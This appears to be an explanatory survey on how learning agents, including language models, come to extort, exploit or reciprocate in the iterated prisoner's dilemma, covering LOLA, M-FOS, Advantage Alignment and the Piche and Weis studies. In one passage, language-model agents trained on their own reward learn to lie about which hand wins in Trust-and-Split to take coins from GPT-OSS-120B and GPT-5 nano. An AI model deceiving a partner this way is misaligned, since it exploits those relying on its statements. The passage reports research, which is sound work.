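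A learner that starts out always defecting can reach this outcome through small improvements. If it tries cooperating once, it loses 0.25 in that round, but the extortioner then has a 30% chance of cooperating. Once the extortioner does, it cooperates for two rounds on average while the learner defects, and each of those rounds is worth an extra 0.75 to the learner. The learner therefore gains 0.45 on average, which is more than the 0.25 it lost. In a simulation with an extortion factor of 5 instead of 3, Press and Dyson had the learner improve by small steps in ten different ways, and it ended up cooperating fully every time.

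Tit-for-tat is the same kind of strategy as extortion, with a factor of 1. Extortion is also cautious because it protects the safe value. The two players' payoffs always add up to at least 0.5 and their surpluses have the same sign, so neither player can average less than 0.25 in the long run. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 0.917 and the partner's falls toward 0.25, the same split that a calculating partner can impose on ARCTIC.

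A partner can refuse extortion by playing tit-for-tat, which makes the two payoffs equal in the long run, but the extortioner's strategy allows equal payoffs only at 0.25 each. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change its terms. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes long laboratory games in which people knew they were playing a computer, and extortionate programs earned more than generous ones.

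Extortioners do badly against each other. Two players using the strategy in the table earn 0.25 each, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. Within months of the discovery, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argued that such strategies would not last in an evolving population. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes that players facing extortion use "unbending" strategies to bring about fairness.

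### Learning to shape a learner

Press and Dyson calculated their strategies by hand. Opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions change what its partner learns, lets agents find similar strategies through training. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with an algorithm called LOLA.

Unlike a naive learner, LOLA changes its policy to earn more against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards, LOLA tries to increase

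$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where η is the size of the partner's learning step. The partner's reward depends on LOLA's policy, so LOLA can influence the direction of that step.

Suppose LOLA cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 0.25 now and raises it by 0.75(a − b) in the next round. If the partner discounts the future very little, it learns to cooperate when a − b is above 1/3. A naive learner ignores this effect on its partner's learning, but LOLA accounts for it and can benefit from widening the gap between a and b, because its partner's cooperation adds 0.75 to LOLA's payoff each round.

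Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0 for exploiting, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. Over 50 training runs, two LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for two naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and the naive learners −1.98. When LOLA played a naive learner, it scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners playing each other, but LOLA gained more.

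LOLA calculates the partner's next learning step from the partner's policy parameters, its payoffs and an assumed learning rule. When the parameters are hidden, LOLA can estimate them from the partner's moves, though less reliably. In Coins, LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters picked up coins of their own color about 80% of the time, while those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color.

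LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

Later shaping methods were better at exploiting naive learners. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), an agent called M-FOS learns by trial and error which policies lead a learning partner to behave in ways that benefit M-FOS. With LOLA's payoffs, M-FOS scored −0.51 against a naive learner, while the naive learner scored −2.14, worse than under mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner had become cooperative enough, then exploited it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) likewise found that every shaping method it tested learned something like extortion against a naive partner.

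### Why two extortioners might cooperate

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that LOLA agents cooperate with each other because of how far ahead they look. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. When it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is trying to extort LOLA in return. LOLA therefore learns how to respond to an extortioner as well as how to extort.

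When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated steps, the simulated partner moved too far from the real one, and cooperation broke down. They then paired a new naive learner with a LOLA agent trained to look 20 steps ahead. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which showed that the LOLA agent had learned extortion rather than constant defection.

If two players both use the extortionate strategy in the table and neither can change, they remain stuck at mutual defection. But if one of them occasionally cooperates after a mutual defection, it loses 0.25 in that round and then gains 0.875 on average before both are defecting again. The other player's net gain is three times as large. Each extortioner thus rewards the other for cooperating more, so if both can learn, both have a reason to do so.

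This only explains how cooperation starts. If one player came to cooperate unconditionally, the other would earn more by defecting. For cooperation to last, both must keep some ability to withdraw it even as they cooperate more often.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the idea with agents that observe a partner learning over a series of games. These learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they learned to cooperate.

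Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other when they trained in a group that included naive learners, but kept defecting against each other without naive learners. Naive learners reward an agent for learning to extort, which gives it a reason to stop defecting all the time. Other learning-aware agents then make extortion less rewarding than cooperation.

### Training against unknown partners

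Meulemans and colleagues needed two classes of agent, with the naive ones updating their policies much more often than the others. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent could play both roles. Their agents are small sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Such a network can adapt during a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters more slowly, over many games. The agent's fast adaptation lets partners extort it, while its slow training can teach it to extort others.

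Each game lasts 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The learner plays half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, with no indication of which kind of partner it faces. Weis and colleagues gave each fixed strategy five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

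Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms: A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a new one. PPI trains a network to predict the course of the game. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favors the action with the better simulated results. They repeated the main experiment with 10 random seeds, which set the starting point and the chance events of a training run. Agents trained with either method came to cooperate with other learners.

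Further experiments tested how this cooperation might arise. In the first, PPI agents trained only against random fixed strategies. They learned to identify each strategy during the game and move toward the best reply.

Few random partners reward cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so in a long game it benefits the player only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points. If the fixed strategies responded only to the learner's last move, about one in eight would meet this condition. Playing against such a mix therefore teaches an agent to identify its partner's strategy and then usually defect.

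Weis and colleagues then stopped training one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the adaptive one by making defection unrewarding. This led the adaptive agent to cooperate while the new agent kept the larger share.

Under PPI, the new agent outscored its victim but earned about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Under A2C, it earned about 1.25, and its irregular play suggested to Weis and colleagues that it had found a more complicated way to exploit its partner.

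Finally, they trained two of the extortioners against each other. Within each game, the agents pressured each other into cooperating more as the rounds went on. Training reinforced this, so later games were more cooperative. The PPI agents did this across 10 seeds. The A2C agents, which were trained on only five seeds, also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The lack of other partners may also have contributed, since an agent that meets only one increasingly cooperative partner gets little practice at withdrawing cooperation.

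In the main experiment, the fixed strategies remained among the agents' opponents throughout, so the agents had to keep adapting. Early in training, they tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and both sides then cooperated more. The agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

### Why diverse and unidentified partners matter

Either of two changes to the training led to mutual defection. In the first, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so the learners played only each other. In the second, they kept the fixed strategies but revealed the partner's identity at the start of each game. Each learner received the exact probabilities of its partner's strategy if that strategy was fixed, or a marker if the partner was another learner.

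An agent that knows its partner's identity doesn't need to adapt during the game. It can learn a best reply to each set of probabilities and a separate policy for other learners. If that policy is to always defect, no learner can get the agent to cooperate. An agent that doesn't know its partner's identity has to respond to what the partner does, which lets another learner influence it.

For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also changed the games used to pretrain the network, so we can't tell from that result alone which change led to defection. A2C had no such pretraining and also ended in defection, so the lack of diverse partners is the more likely cause.

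These tests support the claim that agents need to work out who they are playing, but they don't establish that extortion leads to cooperation. Agents that check every partner for reciprocity might discover it in each other without first learning to extort. Removing the fixed strategies or revealing identities would also remove their reason to check. The evidence for extortion's role comes mainly from the experiments in which Weis and colleagues trained the extortioners first and then paired them. The extortion attempts early in mixed training suggest that something similar happens there, but they may not cause the cooperation.

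Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has stable points under certain conditions. At such a point, no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games the agents currently play. The proof does not show that the agents cooperate there.

### When only one side can extort

Both agents must keep learning to move toward fair cooperation. When Weis and colleagues stopped training one of them, it still adapted within each game, but it could not learn that its way of adapting reduced its reward. The other agent therefore had no incentive to cooperate more fairly. Developers who release a trained adaptive agent with fixed parameters could create the same problem if its partners continue to learn.

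The frozen agent in that experiment had trained only against fixed strategies, so it had never faced an extortioner. Agents from the full mix might resist extortion better. The most direct test would be to train a new exploiter against them, which Weis and colleagues do not report doing.

The victim of one-sided extortion can still earn more than it would from mutual defection. The strategy in the table leaves its victim with 0.45 rather than 0.25, but M-FOS pushed its partner below the mutual-defection payoff. The outcomes differ because Press and Dyson's extortioner must keep rewarding its partner for cooperating, whereas M-FOS can change its policy once the partner has learned to cooperate and profit until the partner adjusts.

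### Other games

Weis and colleagues tested their method only in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can cooperate or retaliate with a single move. The earlier method of Meulemans and colleagues, which trains agents alongside naive learners, has also worked in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other. These learning-aware agents froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by older methods. When they played naive learners, the learning-aware agents left more of the cleaning to their partners, but the naive learners earned more than they did with agents trained by the older methods.

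No one seems to have independently replicated the results of Weis and colleagues yet. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the Weis method among those that act on an agent's own history, without access to the partner's parameters. They point out that such methods keep the learning process inside a network that must be retrained for each game.

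Their alternative, DUOS, learns a rule that updates a separate policy after each match, using the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. During training, 40% of its partners are copies of itself, 40% are naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In a tournament covering five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Coins, DUOS had the highest average score and also did best when playing a copy of itself.

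DUOS provides weaker evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate. When copies play each other in training, Lee and colleagues credit each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this rewards cooperation directly, because cooperating raises the average by 0.5 if the other copy cooperates and by 1.5 if it defects.

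## Language models trained to reciprocate

The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained had to learn the prisoner's dilemma by playing it. A language model's training text already contains a good deal about the game, including advice to play tit-for-tat, so the model might reciprocate without being trained to. Some models do, but a change of wording can stop them, and ordinary training by reward pushes them toward defection. Researchers have had more success with a training rule that favors helping the partner when the agent has been doing well and harming the partner when the agent has been losing.

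### How models play without special training

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions labeled the moves with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. The difference between the two rates is the model's degree of reciprocity, which would be 100 points for tit-for-tat and 0 for a constant defector.

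| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

If these rates carried over to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the first three models would be well above the 33 points needed to make cooperation worthwhile for a patient partner. GPT-5 Nano would give its partner no reason to cooperate, and LLaMA 3.3 70B would slightly reward defection.

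Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and most of the Claude models strict reciprocators, because the Claude models more often cooperate after a defection. The groups overlap on this measure. GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator, although it cooperated after defections less often than Gemini 3 Pro did (1.5% versus 2.8%). The rates also combine first responses to a lapse with long stretches against partners who always defect. Tit-for-tat and a player who never forgives would both score zero after a defection, so these rates can't be used to distinguish them.

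*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) directly tested whether GPT-4 would resume cooperating with a partner that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

The models also differed in the last round. In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso tested each of these two models only once per game and opponent, and only against fixed strategies, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

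The names of the moves can affect a language model's choice more than the payoffs do. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that "defect" did what "cooperate" normally does. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo still opened with "cooperate" in all 20 runs of each version, and they sometimes recommended tit-for-tat in their written reasoning. When Ong renamed the moves X and Y and removed every reference to prisoners, both models mostly changed their opening move to fit the swapped payoffs.

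Neutral labels don't remove the problem entirely, because the rest of the instructions can also change how a model plays. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic character to a model in different formats. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with a plain description and in 23.0% with a more elaborate one. The largest difference between formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

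For GPT-5.2, the same rewording changed cooperation by an average of only 27 points when the partner was a fixed strategy. Reciprocity may explain part of the difference, because when two copies play each other, both receive the new description and each may also respond to the other's reduced cooperation. Ye and colleagues found that the rewording also had a larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they played copies of themselves, but a slightly smaller effect on DeepSeek-V3.2.

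### Three games and what ordinary training does to them

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could make reciprocity more reliable. They used three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They never named the game and called the moves A and B, so that the model couldn't simply recall advice about it.

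In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents see all the values. They ask for items at the same time, and if their requests exceed the supply of an item, the game divides it in proportion to what they asked for.

Suppose there are ten hats, ten books and ten balls. A hat is worth 10 to the agent and 1 to its partner, a book is worth 1 to the agent and 10 to its partner, and a ball is worth 1 to both. A cooperative player asks for all of the item it values more, none of the item its partner values more, and half of the balls. A greedy player asks for everything.

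| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 105 | 105 |
| Greedy | Cooperative | 111.7 | 53.3 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 53.3 | 111.7 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 60 | 60 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Greed earns a player 6.7 more whatever the other does, and costs the other player 51.7.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values the coins more. Each agent sends a message and then asks for a number of coins. To cooperate, the agents have to tell each other their hands and let the winner take the coins. The agents see both hands and both requests before the next round, so each can check whether its partner lied.

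Piche and colleagues first trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent version of GRPO, a standard method for training language models by reward. The agents play several games from the same random starting conditions, and training makes a move more likely if the rewards that followed it were above the average of the other games. Each agent learns only from its own rewards, so it is a naive learner.

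In all three games, the models trained on their own reward ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began with some cooperation but lost it during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly improved on greedy play, then returned to it. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less.

Greedy training also produced agents that could exploit a stronger model. Piche and colleagues trained an agent in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort and did not train. The agent learned to misstate which hand beats which to claim the coins. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted both the false rule and the proposed split, and its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the rule was true.

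An agent trained against GPT-5 nano used the same trick. It began to benefit after about 150 training steps, and the gap in rewards then kept widening. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost. Neither victim could learn from one game to the next, and neither could the frozen agents of Weis and colleagues.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) to train agents that reciprocate. The method is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA, but it needs far less computation because it does not simulate the partner's learning steps.

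The method changes the credit that a move receives in training. Positive credit makes the move more likely and negative credit makes it less likely. In round t, the agent's credit is

$$\text{credit}_t=A^{1}_t+\beta\gamma\,W_t\,A^{2}_t,\qquad W_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{1}_k$$

A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage, or how much more reward it earns from round t onward than it usually would. Ordinary training uses this term alone. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it tends to be positive when the agent's move helps the partner. Wₜ is a running total of the agent's earlier advantages, discounted by γ so that older rounds count less. The designer chooses β, which sets the strength of the added term.

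Training favors moves that help the partner if the account is positive and moves that harm the partner if it is negative, meaning the agent has been losing.

The method multiplies the agent's past by the partner's present because of how the partner learns. Duque and colleagues assume that the partner chooses a move more often the more it earns from that move in the long run. If the partner's move in round 1 benefits the agent, and the agent helps the partner in round 2, the partner earns more from its earlier move and will make it more often. Withholding help after a harmful move leads the partner to make that move less often.

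The table shows how the account changes over a five-round game with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the settings Piche and colleagues chose for their prisoner's dilemma. Real training estimates advantages from the rewards of many games, but for simplicity the advantage here is the current round's payoff minus 0.5, the average of the four payoffs 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The last column gives the added term, βγWₜA²ₜ.

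| Round | Agent | Partner | Account before the round | Agent's advantage | Partner's advantage | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0.225 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | −0.248 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.056 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.227 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.430 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

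The agent loses 0.5 when the partner defects in round 2, which turns the account negative. In round 3 the agent defects, which harms the partner. The account and the effect on the partner are both negative, so their product is positive and training makes this retaliation more likely. If the agent had cooperated in round 3, the added term would have been −0.028, which discourages cooperation. The partner's cooperation in round 3 restores the account, and from round 4 training again favors helping.

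The added term is small at first. When the agent cooperates, it gives up 0.25 in the current round and the partner gains 0.75, which raises the added term by 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.34 times the account. That increase exceeds the agent's 0.25 loss only when the account is above 0.74, which it would reach after four rounds of mutual cooperation. In real training, the agent's own advantage also includes later rewards, so once the partner starts to reciprocate, the ordinary term favors cooperation as well.

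Like ARCTIC's risk capital, the account adds up the agent's own gains and losses. But it exists only during training, where it shapes how the model later plays.

With the simplified advantages, the account would also make the agent as patient as ARCTIC. After a very long run of mutual cooperation, the account would approach 2.25, and the partner could defect four times in a row before the account turned negative. Real advantages are relative to similar games, so cooperation no longer counts as a gain once it is normal. The account therefore stays near zero, and a single defection can turn it negative. This may be why the trained agents retaliate so quickly.

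Duque and colleagues prove that the added term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to draw agents toward reciprocity before they settle on defection. In their experiments with 16-round games, small networks learned to reciprocate and ended up close to tit-for-tat. The cooperation language models show before training should make reciprocity easier for them to learn.

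Piche and colleagues tried values of the strength β from 0.5 to 2 and chose the smallest that reliably led away from greedy play. If β is too low, the agents behave like naive learners. If it is too high, they can earn credit by harming both themselves and their partners, because an agent that lowers its own reward makes its account negative, and harming the partner then produces a positive term.

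Piche and colleagues also had each agent play half its training games against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not specialize in playing against its latest version. When they kept these games but set β to zero, the agents did not learn cooperative strategies.

### How the trained agents played

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with eight random seeds for each game and evaluated it over 256 games per seed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of themselves, where steady cooperation earns 3. They also earned close to the full cooperative payoff against a partner who always cooperated, even though defecting would have earned them 5.

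Against an opponent that always defected, the trained models earned slightly less than the 1 point a round they would have earned by always defecting. Piche and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the first round, when the agent cooperates and earns nothing. Exact tit-for-tat would average 0.9 points a round over the ten rounds.

In one of their example games, the agent responded to a single defection by defecting in the next round, then went back to cooperating once its partner had cooperated again. GPT-4 had never done so in the earlier test.

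In Split No-Comm, the trained agents earned about 86% of the full-cooperation payoff and lost little to greedy partners. But two greedy agents would already earn about 65% of that payoff if the item both agents value equally, such as balls, is worth 1 as often as 10. The trained agents therefore gained about three-fifths of what cooperation could add.

The agents also forgave less readily than in the prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper compared their strategy in Split No-Comm to grim trigger, the strategy of Lerer and Peysakhovich's Grim agent. In an example from the later version, the agent responded to one greedy request by acting greedily for two rounds before it cooperated again.

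Players in Trust-and-Split have to talk, so Piche and colleagues could not write simple cooperators and defectors for it. Instead, they trained cooperators on joint rewards and defectors on individual rewards, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did for amTFT. The cooperators earned the maximum with each other, but defectors exploited them easily. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with the cooperators and with copies of themselves, and almost always defected against the defectors.

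In the hardest test, Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a naive learner against it. The learner did not find a way to earn more than the frozen agent, and it came to cooperate because greedy play earned it less. A frozen agent can therefore resist a partner that keeps learning if the agent already acts in ways that make defection less rewarding than cooperation. But the test used only one training method for the learner. A partner trained with a different method, or given more time to experiment with its messages, might find a weakness that this learner missed.

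Training did not always succeed. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its text during generation drifted away from those used in training. The updates became less accurate, and the model often stopped following the required answer format. Anyone using the method would have to test each trained agent before relying on it.

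### Rewards, rounds and partners

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, because A²ₜ depends on them, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would. A developer who controls both players, as Piche and colleagues did, can easily supply the rewards. Two companies training rival agents would have to share or estimate them.

All the training games last ten rounds, so an agent could learn to defect in the last round. The trained agents mostly did not do this with each other. They averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, and would have averaged at most 2.8 if both had defected in round 10. These language models have not been tested on games of unknown or much longer length.

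The tests also involve only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which multiplies the agent's account by the sum of the other players' advantages:

$$\text{credit}^{\,i}_t=A^{i}_t+\beta\gamma\,W^{i}_t\sum_{j\ne i}A^{j}_t$$

The agent keeps a single account for the whole group. If one player exploits the agent, the balance falls, and training then favors moves that harm all the other players, even those who have always cooperated. This problem cannot arise with two players, because the agent has only one partner to reward or punish.

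## Selfish learners in a population and the level of reciprocity that makes cooperation pay

Most of the methods described so far give an agent a built-in reason to respond to defection, such as a budget, a debit or an extra term in training. Wolfe and Plotkin studied naive learners, which have none. In simulations with 2,500 of these agents, the population ended up defecting permanently if they all learned at the same speed, and playing generous tit-for-tat if some learned faster than others.

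### Two numbers and a threshold

Wolfe and Plotkin describe a strategy by two probabilities. An agent cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q, its forgiveness, after its partner has defected. Game theorists call such strategies reactive because they depend only on the partner's last move. The degree of reciprocity is r = p − q.

| Strategy | p | q | Degree of reciprocity |
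|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives half of all defections | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Constant cooperators and constant defectors have the same degree of reciprocity, since neither responds to what the partner does. A selfish partner therefore has the same incentive to defect against both.

To see how much reciprocity is enough, let x₁ be the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates over a long game, and x₂ its partner's share. With payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, each cooperative move costs the agent 0.25 and gives its partner 0.75, so the agent's average payoff is 0.25 + 0.75x₂ − 0.25x₁. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and r₂ more often after cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Substituting this into the payoff gives

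$$\text{payoff}=0.25+0.75\,q_2+(0.75\,r_2-0.25)\,x_1$$

The agent gains by cooperating more only if the last bracket is positive, which requires the partner's degree of reciprocity, r₂, to exceed 1/3. For any cost c and benefit b, r₂ must exceed c/b. This assumes a patient agent. If later rounds count for less, the partner must reciprocate more strongly. Setting r₂ to 1 gives the patience condition for tit-for-tat.

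### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat is well above the threshold, but it copes badly with mistakes. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time. Tit-for-tat then has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, and when two copies play each other, the share of rounds in which each cooperates settles where

$$x=0.01+0.98\,x$$

The solution is x = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if the players make a mistake once in a thousand rounds or once in a million. Rarer mistakes start fewer "vendettas" (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*), but each one lasts longer because only another mistake can end it. In the long run, the two players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns exploiting each other. Each earns 0.5 a round, the same as two players who move at random.

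The decline takes time. If both players intend to cooperate at the start, each has a 91% chance of cooperating in round 10 but only a 57% chance in round 100. Most of the decline therefore doesn't show up in short games like the ten-round ones that Piche and colleagues used for their language models.

Forgiveness repairs the damage by letting players stop retaliating without waiting for a second mistake. The table shows long-run results for strategies that respond to cooperation with cooperation 99% of the time, playing against a copy of themselves and against a partner who defects in 99% of rounds.

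| Chance of forgiving a defection | Cooperation between two copies | Each copy's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.262 |
| 0.10 | 91% | 0.705 | 0.329 |
| 0.33 | 97% | 0.735 | 0.502 |
| 0.657 | 98.5% | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.745 | 0.923 |

Forgiving one defection in ten restores more than 80% of the payoff that tit-for-tat loses to mistakes. Further forgiveness adds little to the copies' payoffs, while the defector's payoff keeps rising. When the chance of forgiveness reaches 0.657, the strategy's degree of reciprocity has fallen to 1/3, and defecting against it yields the same payoff as cooperating. Beyond that point, defecting yields a higher payoff.

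Wolfe and Plotkin reserve the name generous tit-for-tat for the strategy at this limit, which forgives with probability 1 − c/b, minus a small allowance for errors. The limit depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting once against a cooperator gains 2 points. A player who then returns to cooperating loses 3 points in the next round if the partner retaliates. The partner can therefore forgive at most a third of defections without making defection advantageous.

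Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that a population of imitators can evolve to this limit. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated their simulation with 121 reactive strategies, using values of p and q spaced about 0.1 apart. Strategies that earned more than average took up a larger share of the next generation. Near-constant defectors spread first, by exploiting the more cooperative strategies. Once few of those were left, tit-for-tat overtook the defectors, and by the 250th generation it had almost eliminated them. Tit-for-tat then gave way to strategies that forgave 10%, then 20%, and finally 30% of defections. Evolution stopped at 30%, the highest value on the grid below one third.

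This result depends on partial forgiveness. Baek and colleagues simulated a population of 100 limited to reactive strategies without randomness, so players had to forgive either every defection or none. Constant cooperators replaced tit-for-tat players because they avoided repeated retaliation, then defectors replaced the constant cooperators, and the cycle began again. In one setting, the population spent 62% of the time in constant defection.

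Among imitators, a strategy also has to survive until it becomes useful. In Grim's simulation, the eventual winner's share fell to less than a trillionth of its starting value before it recovered. A real population would need about a hundred trillion members for even one of them to still be using the strategy at that point. Learners don't have this problem, because they can switch to a strategy that nobody currently uses.

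### How the population learns

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, every agent plays a long game against every agent in the population. All agents then adjust their p and q simultaneously, each in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest. An agent's learning rate η sets how far it moves. Agents using this method, called gradient ascent, don't imitate others or forecast how others will change.

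The effect of a small increase in p or q can be written as

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial p_1}=\frac{(b\,r_2-c)\,x_2}{1-r_1r_2},\qquad \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial q_1}=\frac{(b\,r_2-c)\,(1-x_2)}{1-r_1r_2}$$

where π is the agent's payoff against one partner. Both expressions contain br₂ − c, the net return on a cooperative move, so a partner above the threshold pulls both probabilities up and a partner below it pulls both down. The factors x₂ and 1 − x₂ are there because an agent uses p only after its partner cooperates and q only after its partner defects. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ makes the effect larger when both players reciprocate, since each can then return the other's cooperation many times.

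The main simulations used a cost-benefit ratio of 1/2, which made cooperation harder to sustain than with the ratio of 1/3 used here. Each agent started with random values of p and q, which had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999, as if players made a mistake once in a thousand moves. Every agent in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

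### Forgiveness collapses

At the start, only about one agent in eight has a degree of reciprocity above 1/2, and the average is zero. Cooperating in such a population reduces an agent's payoff, so every agent lowers both p and q.

The fast learners lower p and q first. If two agents both start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.9, an agent with a learning rate of 0.39 lowers p by about 0.07 and q by about 0.12 in its first step, while an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers them by only about 0.002 and 0.003.

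The fast learners are defecting almost constantly before the slow agent has changed much. The slow agent now rarely meets cooperation, so it uses q in nearly every round, and q falls while p barely changes. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that in a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so an agent can lose all its forgiveness while p drops by only about 0.001. A slow learner that began with a high p therefore stops forgiving defection but still returns cooperation, which makes it close to tit-for-tat.

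When all agents learn at the same rate, they adjust while cooperation is still common, so they use p often and learn to lower it.

### The unforgiving phase

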